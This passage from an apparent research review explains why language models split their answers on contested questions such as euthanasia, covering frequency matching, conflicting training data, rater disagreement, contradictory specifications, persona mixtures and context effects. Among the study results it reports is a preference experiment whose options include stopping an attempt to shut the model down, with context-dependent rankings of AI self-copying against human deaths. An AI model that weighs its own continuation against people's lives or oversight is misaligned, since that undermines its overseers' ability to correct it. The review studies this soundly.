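Researchers usually test which answer a model prefers by checking whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this pairwise comparison can be biased toward the correct answer. Suppose the random error for a problem could have taken 12 forms, and the model hasn't memorized which one appeared in training. It might give 50% to the correct answer and split the other 50% among the wrong ones, about 4% each. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model has no overall preference for correct answers.

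To avoid this problem, he compared the correct answer with every wrong answer that his error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(each possible wrong answer))

Frequency matching gives a share of 50% no matter how many forms the errors take. The results below are for the main corpus, averaged over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer wins the pair | Random errors: correct answer's share | Coherent errors: correct answer's share, equal-length answers |
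|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest network departed from frequency matching by nine percentage points, rather than the 37 that the pairwise measure suggests. With coherent errors, it stayed very close to 50%.

Small networks also give probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so the smaller networks' low shares don't mean that they favored wrong answers. On a related set of problems with no errors, the largest network gave 99.7% to the correct answer, while the smallest gave only 64.1% because it had too little capacity.

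Why the share of random errors shrinks is less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that networks favor whichever set of answers is easier to compress. The main evidence was that pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. On the new measure, the correct answer's share hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%), so Krestnikov withdrew the experiment as evidence for that explanation.

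A later experiment suggests that the predictability of the wrong answers matters. Networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters trained on wrong answers from a fixed set. When the wrong answer was chosen at random, the correct answer's share on new problems was 54–57%. The share was 43–45% when one digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, so that the network could learn the pattern.

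Even then, the correct answer remained more likely than the wrong answer produced by the false pattern. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65% of the two answers' combined probability. The drop below 50% may therefore reflect less confidence in the arithmetic, but Krestnikov couldn't distinguish this from a shift towards the false pattern.

When the errors were coherent, frequency mattered more than correctness. The networks ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A network that matched frequencies exactly would rank the more common answer first in every pair, so these networks matched them only roughly on individual problems.

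Opposing views on euthanasia are probably more like coherent errors than random ones. Someone who thinks personal autonomy settles the matter gives predictable answers to many related questions, and so does someone who thinks life is sacred. If Krestnikov's result carries over, pretraining should preserve both views in roughly the proportions found in the texts. But the experiments used small networks solving formal problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. One training setup with a single false rule also favoured the correct answer, by about six points at 86 million parameters.

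### Disputed facts

In an earlier study, *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect with real disagreements. They collected disputed facts from the edit histories of controversial Wikipedia articles by finding cases where one editor replaced a word and another changed it back, then filtering out vandalism and synonyms. This gave 694 questions with two competing answers each. They compared the disputed facts with facts that change over time and facts that don't change.

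Researchers tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba. For each question, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how spread out the probability was across the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, ignores differences in phrasing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The models showed more signs of conflicting knowledge on disputed and changing facts than on stable ones.

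That is what the loss derivation predicts, but the evidence is indirect. Marjanović and colleagues couldn't search the models' training data, so they used the number of reversed edits to estimate how disputed a fact was. They also note that a lack of information can cause high entropy, as can conflicting information. In a more controlled test, *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) found higher final-layer entropy in a model trained on contradictory biographies of fictional people than in one trained without the contradictions.

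Both groups call this "intra-memory conflict". The term refers to contradictory information from training and doesn't imply that two processes inside the network compete.

Marjanović and colleagues also gave the models a passage supporting one answer. Passages with altered facts changed the models' answers most when the original fact was stable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, calls this result counterintuitive. A passage might be expected to have the most effect when the model is undecided. Part of the reason may be that a model's answers can change more when it starts out certain than when it starts out split.

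### Do some sources count for more?

The derivation gives each text equal weight, but a network might learn more from some texts than from others. Li and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on conflicting claims favoured those in formal, well-written text with few spelling errors, according to summaries by Krestnikov and by Pham and colleagues. A view that appears mostly in academic articles might then influence the model more than its share of the corpus would suggest.

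The evidence about claims in a prompt is more detailed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose between them. The researchers then added invented sources to the tables and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed, which showed which sources the models favoured.

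Models generally favoured claims from government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

Most models also chose a side when they didn't have to. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts without named sources, Qwen2.5 7B gave it an average probability of only 2%, although nothing in the prompt showed which table was right. Some larger models gave it a much higher probability, up to 59% for Qwen2.5 32B.

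These experiments tested only conflicts within a prompt, where a model can compare the sources of two tables side by side. During pretraining, the two claims may be billions of words apart, and each changes the weights separately. The same model might favor a government agency over an anonymous user in a prompt and still have learned more from anonymous users, because they wrote more of the corpus.

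### Raters who disagree

Post-training can introduce new contradictions. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers yes to no is

P(yes preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_yes − r_no)))

The reward model trains on the same logarithmic loss as before. If 60% of raters prefer yes and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring yes is 0.6, so r_yes − r_no is about 0.41, the log-odds of a 60/40 split. The raters' disagreement thus becomes a small difference in score. As Saravanan and colleagues showed for anonymous choices, we can't tell from this number whether the raters had firm opposing views or weak ones.

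The next stage trains the assistant to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

new log-odds of yes = old log-odds + (r_yes − r_no)/β

Suppose the model starts with a 60% probability of answering yes, so its log-odds are also about 0.41. If β is 1, the probability rises to 69%. If β is 0.1, the score difference counts ten times as much and the probability rises to 99%, so the assistant almost always says yes even though the raters and the corpus were both split 60/40.

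The minority view can become the dominant answer in the same way. If 60% of the raters prefer no, the same calculation with a β of 0.1 gives a drop in the probability of yes from 60% to about 3%. An assistant can therefore answer consistently even if its training corpus is divided, and its answer may be the opposite of the more common one in the corpus.

Real training may not reach this solution, and raters usually compare whole responses rather than single words. People who disagree about euthanasia might all prefer a response that sets out both sides. Post-training would then move probability from both "yes" and "no" to "it depends". Similarly, Osman and colleagues found that Gemma gave more neutral answers after post-training.

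Sample dialogues can also concentrate the probability on one side. Developers usually train the model to imitate them before training it on preferences. If nearly all the dialogues on a topic take the same side, q for those texts is close to 1, and the loss derivation predicts a nearly unanimous answer. But the split in the older texts may remain in the weights. That may be why, in the study by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o described disagreements more accurately than it reflected them in its role-play answers.

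### Rules that contradict each other

Developers also write documents, often called specifications or constitutions, that say how a model should behave. They use them to create training examples or to grade answers, frequently with another model as the grader. If two principles require different answers, or graders interpret a principle differently, similar answers may receive opposite grades.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They paired values from a list of 3,307, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had models write requests in which the two conflict. In one request, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

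Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then responded to more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model rated each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The models' responses differed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

To find out whether the rules were partly responsible, Zhang and colleagues checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. If the rules were clear, strong disagreement should make it less common for all five to fail, because more varied responses are more likely to include one that complies.

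Some requests seemed to have no compliant response. If someone asks for information that could be useful for research but also dangerous, refusing conflicts with the principle "assume best intentions", and answering conflicts with the safety rules. Other principles were open to interpretation. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer emphasised fairness and another's emphasised markets, and the check found that both answers broke the rule to be objective.

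The three models that did the checking, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often disagreed as well. Each pair gave the same verdict 68–77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted a response that listed only accurate topics, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories was a failure of accuracy. If such models graded responses for training, similar responses could receive contradictory feedback.

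Zhang and colleagues' results don't show that contradictory rules make a single model give opposite answers. They compared different models, with one score per model for each request, so they didn't measure how often a model disagreed with itself. Some of the differences between models may be due to random sampling, and models from the same company also differ in size and training data. Conflicting rules don't necessarily lead to opposite answers, since a model might learn to favour one principle every time.

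### Tracing an opinion to documents

Researchers need access to a real model's training data to show that its answer comes from contradictory texts. Companies rarely disclose this data, so most of this work uses models whose training data is public. Researchers then have to find the relevant documents, determine which side each one takes, and connect them to the model's answers.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on issues such as abortion and voting rights, with documents from five open corpora and a survey of the public. The researchers found the documents by searching for keywords. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 in a corpus called Dolma. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. The researchers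 then asked eight models about each case 30 times.

The models' answers correlated significantly with the documents but not strongly with public opinion. This fits the idea that models learn the proportions of views in their training texts rather than in the population. However, only two of the eight models were trained directly on the corpus used for comparison. For the others, the researchers had either a similar corpus or none.

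Their measure also can't identify data conflict. For each case, they averaged the documents' ratings and converted the average into a probability. A hundred neutral documents would give the same result as 50 that strongly support the decision and 50 that strongly oppose it, but only the second set contains contradictory claims.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted supporting and opposing documents separately. They examined the corpora of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, and scored the documents' stance on eight policy issues as

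stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

A 60/40 split gives a stance of 0.2. The study measured the models' stances on 239 policy statements. Each statement was put in 72 different prompts, and each prompt was sampled 30 times at temperature 1, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

Across the eight issues, the stances of the documents and the models had an average correlation of 0.88. Law and order had the weakest stance both in the data and in the models' answers. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

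A high correlation doesn't show that p equals q, because correlation ignores scale. If documents were 55%, 60% and 65% in favour of three policies and the model was 70%, 80% and 90% in favour, the correlation would be perfect. The four pretraining datasets also had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's stances would probably correlate with those of a corpus it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation.

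There is some evidence that post-training data is more one-sided than pretraining data. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining data, but 6.3 in OLMo 3's example dialogues and 4.5 in its preference data. The example dialogues had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. On each issue, all versions of OLMo 3 leaned the same way, so post-training seems to have changed the strength of the model's opinions rather than their direction. This evidence comes from a single family of models, and Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data.

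In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text from articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They split documents into five-word sequences and measured how similar the sets of sequences were, as described on the study's accompanying page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

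Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a search by publisher would have missed most of them. But matching only finds copied wording, so it would miss an essay that made the same argument in different words.

Influence functions offer a more direct connection between a document and an answer. They estimate how much the model's probability of an answer would change if a training document had slightly more weight:

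change in log P(yes) per unit of weight ≈ g_yesᵀ H⁻¹ g_doc

Here g_yes and g_doc measure how the log-probabilities of the answer "yes" and of the document change with each of the network's parameters, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. A document gets a positive score if learning it also makes "yes" more likely. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model. An opinion that depends on thousands of documents may have no single document with a large score. The estimate applies to small changes in a document's weight, so removing all of those documents could have a different effect from the sum of their scores.

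The most convincing test is to change the documents and train the model again. Training from scratch would be extremely expensive, so Waight and colleagues took copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B and gave each additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave each version the same English-language post-training.

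A version of the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state news or web text had smaller effects. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the version trained on web text answered yes. The version trained on other state news described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news answered no.

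This is causal evidence that pretraining texts can reverse an answer, even with post-training afterwards. The effect may differ in size in ordinary pretraining, because this model saw the new articles last and had seen relatively little Chinese before. The 80% figure is how often one version's answers were more favourable than another's, so it doesn't measure how often either version would contradict itself. To test frequency matching, researchers could vary the proportion of opposing articles, say from 20% to 80%, and check whether the proportion of yes answers in repeated samples followed.

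## Varied speakers and contexts in the training data

### A mixture of speakers

Contradictory texts often come from different kinds of writer. If Catholic newspapers mostly reject euthanasia and humanist magazines mostly defend it, any cue in the prompt about who is writing helps to predict the answer. The probability of yes for a prompt x is then an average over the kinds of speaker s, where each kind counts in proportion to its probability given the prompt:

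p(yes | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) × p(yes | s, x)

Suppose two kinds of speaker could be answering the question about euthanasia. Speaker A has 60% of the weight and says yes 90% of the time. Speaker B has 40% of the weight and says yes 15% of the time. The overall rate of yes answers is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60.

Naming the speaker in the prompt puts all the weight on that speaker, so the rate of yes answers rises to 90% for A or falls to 15% for B. An earlier answer in the same conversation is also a cue. After one yes, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of (0.6 × 0.9)/0.60 = 0.9. If the speakers have the same rates on a related question, such as whether assisted suicide is acceptable, the probability of a second yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.825. Under pure data conflict, no cue predicts the answer, so the rate stays at 60% in every case.

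| Situation | Yes, with varied speakers | Yes, under pure data conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No cue about the speaker | 60% | 60% |
| Prompt names speaker A | 90% | 60% |
| Prompt names speaker B | 15% | 60% |
| Related question, after a yes | 82.5% | 60% |
| Related question, after a no | 26% | 60% |

If someone asked both questions in each of many conversations, the two answers would match 79% of the time with varied speakers and 52% of the time under pure data conflict. But a high match rate doesn't by itself show that the model has learned about speakers, because it might just repeat the word it used before. A better follow-up is a question to which speaker A would say no, such as whether euthanasia should be a crime. This control seems necessary because some of the models in Huang's experiment strongly favoured one word.

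Pure data conflict is also an extreme case. Most documents have one author, so a claim at the start nearly always helps predict later ones.

The formula has a weakness too, because it can fit any rate of yes if researchers define the speakers by their answers. To test the idea, they have to use something else, such as the speakers' profession or the website they write for. The formula also doesn't describe the network's internal structure. *R²A* (2026), a paper on controlling the personas that models adopt, splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, but notes that the network needn't have a separate component for each.

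### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

In a small experiment, a network learned to separate speakers without labels. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of propositions, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions by one unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, then sampled new ones from it.

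The new articles often contradicted one another, but each tended to reflect one kind of author. Of the samples, 31% fitted the first set of beliefs, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training data, so the network had matched how often each kind of author appeared, not just how often each proposition did.

Andreas also found that the network's internal state contained information about the kind of author. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Halfway through an article, a probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind of author, it generated that author's propositions 89% of the time.

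Lists of propositions are far simpler than real opinions, and the authors' beliefs differed sharply. But Andreas describes a similar result with real text, from a 2017 study by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. Reviewers disagree about the same products, but a single review usually keeps to one attitude. One unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

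Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have its own belief about a disputed proposition. On this view, there is no answer to what such a model thinks about euthanasia until the context specifies who is speaking. The argument is about models trained only to predict text, so it might not apply after post-training.

### Characters in superposition

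*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It describes a chatbot as keeping many possible characters in "superposition", which here means a probability distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, like p(s | x) in the formula. As the conversation continues, some characters are ruled out and others become more likely.

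Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes/no questions. A person would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot generates each answer to fit the previous ones without having settled on an object. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

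*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a version of the game for students and compares it to one that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the object also emerges from the questions.

Commitment is a matter of degree, though. If the chatbot named the same object in 95 of 100 regenerated replies, its earlier answers would have nearly determined the object. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could write down an object in a hidden monologue and refer to it later. Many current models reason in text before replying, so they may commit to an object even though the models of 2023 didn't, if they can still read that reasoning later in the game.

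The game also doesn't show what the alternatives are. If a model says yes to euthanasia and then no when the answer is regenerated, that doesn't show that two characters were available, because the split could have other causes. The evidence for characters is that each answer goes with a wider pattern, such as the same speaker's views on abortion or religious authority.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no authentic voice behind the role-play, only characters that it can produce. They don't claim that the network explicitly represents these characters. They focus on the base model, so their account leaves open how much of the superposition of characters remains after post-training.

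### How far post-training narrows the choice

The usual reply is that post-training selects one fairly stable character, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the most detailed version of this account, although they say the basic idea isn't new and credit Andreas and Shanahan among others. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example has input x and output y, a character's weight changes roughly as follows:

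new weight of s ∝ old weight of s × p(y | s, x)

Training on one subject can therefore change the answers on another. Suppose the model sees ten dialogues that never mention euthanasia, and speaker A would be 1.2 times as likely as speaker B to write the reply in each. The odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 9.3, which gives A 90% of the weight. The probability that the model answers yes to the question about euthanasia rises from 60% to 83%. Real training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps and may not follow Bayes' rule this closely.

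Several experiments have produced changes of this kind. *The persona selection model* cites one by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about people. The Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled, even though the stories contained no direct information about it. This is causal evidence that characters in training texts can influence a chatbot's behaviour, but it doesn't show that several characters remain available to the model and can lead it to give opposite answers.

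There is also evidence that post-training reuses what the network learned earlier. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion were as accurate on base models as on the assistants built from them. Marks and colleagues mention similar findings for other concepts, but warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to find them more often.

In the formal version of the "one stable character" account, post-training leaves a distribution over possible versions of the Assistant, and chance and context still affect which version appears in a conversation. The account explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts. Its disagreement with the superposition view is therefore about how narrow the remaining distribution is, particularly on contested questions.

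In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move from their default character. They had three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to helpful professional ones. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way from the professional end to the fantastical end, but much closer to the middle on the next nine directions. Google's base model had nearly the same directions, so they probably come from pretraining.

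Ordinary requests, such as help with coding, kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of this space but "only loosely tethers" it there. They didn't test whether this movement changed the models' opinions. The main direction measures how much a character resembles an assistant, and two equally professional advisers can disagree about euthanasia. A model could therefore stay near the Assistant end and still vary its answer to the same question, for example by saying yes 60% of the time.

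Whether the Assistant has a settled opinion probably also depends on the developer. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* claims that most large AI companies have specified how the Assistant should behave but made almost no effort to give it a consistent character. The post gives no measurements, but the distinction is useful because instructions to be friendly and truthful don't settle a moral dispute.

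*Open Character Training* (2025) used a more deliberate method to train three small open models to adopt each of 11 personas. The training used handwritten constitutions, pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and texts in which the model describes itself. Such training could stop a model from giving opposite answers to a contested question if the constitution settled that question. But if the constitution didn't address end-of-life care, for example, several versions of the character, with different views on it, might still fit the constitution.

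Another objection is that a model may not form its identity by choosing among ready-made characters. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* compares models with people, who know how they have behaved before and can reflect on it. The post argues that although inference is involved, it isn't best understood as narrowing down a fixed set of personalities. If that is right for models, the set of speakers in the formula could change as a model reflects on its own answers, and fixed weights would describe the model poorly.

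The mixture also can't easily account for contradictions within a single answer, because each sample is supposed to come from one speaker. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, then replied that the sum was incorrect, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was trying to combine two conflicting expectations of the Assistant: that it says no to simple yes/no arithmetic questions and that it is knowledgeable. A simpler possibility is a bias towards the word "no", like the one Huang measured in another Claude model. Either way, the contradiction doesn't seem to come from a choice between two coherent speakers.

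### The same choice in five contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of how context affects models' preferences, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They varied the task in which a model had to choose between two options, which they call the deployment context. The model wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script, or it just compared the options. None of the prompts told the model what kind of person to be, although a vlog script calls for the first person.

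The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-30B. They made more than 1.2 million choices in total, at temperature 1, and could write up to 768 tokens before each choice.

About half of the choices were between countries. The researchers used 15 countries and six questions. Four of the questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, had more objective answers. The models compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order.

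For each model and question, the researchers then tested whether a pair of contexts led to different choices, ignoring choices that had changed with the order of the options. Of the 300 comparisons, 111 (37%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 15 at the 5% threshold they used. The significant share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the more objective questions.

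On matters of taste, the rankings also shifted in the same direction for all five models. Compared with its own average across contexts, each model ranked countries in the Global South higher in vlog scripts and countries in the Global North higher when there was no writing task. Without a writing task, Llama 3.3 70B ranked northern countries an average of 2.7 places above southern ones, but in vlog scripts the gap was only 0.7 places. A prompt that specifies no context may therefore not be a neutral baseline.

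Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most significant comparisons (33 of 60) and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest (15 of 60). This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's preferences moved further, because a shift of the same size is easier to detect when choices are less noisy. Claude's choices changed with the order of the options 14% of the time, compared with 24% for Llama.

The rest of the choices were between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a given region, receiving a million dollars or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. For each context, the researchers fitted a utility model, which gives an outcome a higher number the more often the language model chooses it. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing an AI system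 from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, meaning how many units of one outcome are worth one unit of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for the small Llama model to 3.68 for Claude.

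The 2.47 ratio compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair of outcomes. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times. Five noisy estimates of the same rate would also differ from each other, so some of the 2.47 ratio is probably due to noise. Exchange rates are also very unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which may explain why a few rates changed more than a hundredfold.

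### Compared with wording and temperature

The researchers repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with different wording and at different temperatures to test whether any change in the prompt would have had the same effect.

| What changed, for Llama 3.3 70B | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
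| Temperature, from 1 to a lower setting | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The effect of context was clearly larger, and it persisted with the new wording, where 31 of 60 comparisons between contexts were significant. However, the new wording was a light paraphrase that mostly replaced one verb with another, so that "writing" a news article became "producing" one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly found that small edits had little effect on moral verdicts, while retelling a story from another point of view had a large effect. The comparison therefore shows that context matters more than a change of verb, but not that it matters more than every change that keeps the meaning.

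The temperature test compared the overall pattern of choices at two temperatures, so its result doesn't mean that repeated answers were stable. A model that chose Brazil over Canada 60% of the time at one temperature and 69% at the other might show little difference. The researchers didn't run either control on the 50 outcomes, so there is no baseline for the shift in exchange rates.

Removing the written reasoning raised the number of significant comparisons between countries from 22 to 41 of 60 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the effect doesn't depend on the model writing an article or essay first. For Qwen, removing it reduced the median shift in exchange rates from a factor of over 2.3 to 1.36. Reasoning within a context may amplify the effect on exchange rates, though the two results come from different models and tasks.

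### Is varied training data the cause?

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different contexts activate different values a model learned in pretraining. Reddit posts and news articles come from different groups of people, and a model trained on both might learn each group's preferences along with its style. The researchers argue that pretraining is the more likely source because the effect appeared in models from three countries and with different architectures.

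This inference is plausible but weak. The models also had similar post-training, which could have taught them to adapt their answers to the format. The study changed the prompts but not the training data, so it shows that choices depend on context in a structured way but can't show why.

In the mixture formula, a new context can change either the speakers' weights or how often each speaker says yes. Suppose that asking for a vlog script raises the overall rate of yes from 60% to 75%. Speaker A's weight might have risen from 60% to 80% while both speakers kept the same opinions. Or the weights might have stayed the same while speaker B began saying yes 52.5% of the time instead of 15%. The second case needn't involve varied speakers, because a single writer may pick different examples for a video and for a newspaper. Someone who prefers Switzerland might still choose Brazil for a vlog because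 it would be livelier. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

Base models provide a partial check, since a context effect that comes from pretraining should already be present in them. In a further experiment, nine models, including two base models, wrote essays in the same five contexts, and classifiers scored the emotions and personality traits in the text. The base models' ranks among the nine models shifted with context about as much as the assistants' did. But the differences behind these ranks were typically only 0.3 percentage points, and the experiment didn't measure the preferences studied in the main experiments.

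The study also doesn't show whether a model's answers vary within one context. A model could give one answer in a news article and the opposite in a Reddit post, yet always give the same answer to the same prompt. Varied speakers can explain a 60/40 split on an identical prompt only if the prompt leaves it unclear who is speaking and the model can still imitate different speakers after post-training. Evidence that context changes the average answer doesn't establish either condition.

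Experiments that change the training data are more informative. Waight and colleagues reversed a model's answer about China by adding state media articles to its training data, but they didn't vary which kind of speaker held which opinion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to doing that. Its method inserts short first-person reflections into pretraining documents, each after a marker that signals a change of speaker. The reflections all express one set of values, with the aim of replacing a "random mix of inherited pretraining personas" with a single persona. If that mix causes opposite answers, models trained this way should give fewer of them. A decrease would be hard to interpret, though, because the reflections also add many texts that take the same side.

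A cleaner experiment would keep the number of texts on each side fixed and change only who writes them. Researchers could train one model on a corpus where Reddit posts mostly approve of euthanasia and news articles mostly oppose it, and another on a corpus with the opinions swapped. If context changes a model's answer because different speakers in the training data hold different opinions, the two models should lean in opposite directions when writing a Reddit post but give similar answers to a prompt without cues.

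## Whether a stable preference lies behind the answers

Trhlik and colleagues described a model's choices in each context with utilities, numbers that place every option on one scale. Software can fit these numbers to almost any set of choices, even random ones, so they don't prove that the model has preferences. To call a 60/40 split on euthanasia a preference for yes, we need evidence that the model also leans towards yes with other prompts.

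### Three states behind the same split

The model might have a weak but real preference, so that it leans slightly towards yes even when the wording changes or the question is about assisted suicide. It might instead be indifferent, and an irrelevant cue decides the answer, such as which option the prompt lists first. Or it might have no preference beyond the single prompt. Each wording then has its own probability of yes, and knowing one doesn't help to predict the others.

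A preference is weak if the model leans only slightly to one side, and shallow if the lean doesn't hold across related questions and wordings. A model that supports assisted dying 60% of the time on every question about it has a weak preference, but not a shallow one. If a model instead supports it 99% of the time under one wording and opposes it 99% of the time under another, its tendency on each prompt is strong but shallow.

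### The Thurstonian model

The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, converts a split into a difference in utility. It treats the utility of each option as a random quantity that takes a new value every time someone asks. For option A, these values follow a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently,

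P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Since Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, a 60/40 split means that the gap between the average utilities is about 0.25 times the standard deviation of the difference in utilities. If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the averages are 0.36 apart.

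A single split shows only how large the gap between two average utilities is relative to their variation. A small gap between two steady utilities gives 60%, and so does a gap ten times as large between utilities that vary ten times as much. Comparisons with further options can separate these cases, because the same averages and standard deviations have to account for all the choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and all three utilities vary equally. The two gaps add up to 0.51 standard deviations of the difference between two utilities, so the model should pick A over C 69% of the time. If it usually picks C instead, the two earlier splits didn't reflect a common scale.

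The table applies the formula to the euthanasia question, on the assumption that a stronger case, such as a dying patient in constant pain who has repeatedly asked to die, adds 1 to the gap in favour of yes.

| State | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first | "Yes" listed first, stronger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for yes | 60% yes | 60% yes | 89% yes |
| Indifference, with a pull towards the first option | 60% yes | 40% yes | 89% yes |
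| No preference beyond the prompt | 60% yes | unpredictable | unpredictable |

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

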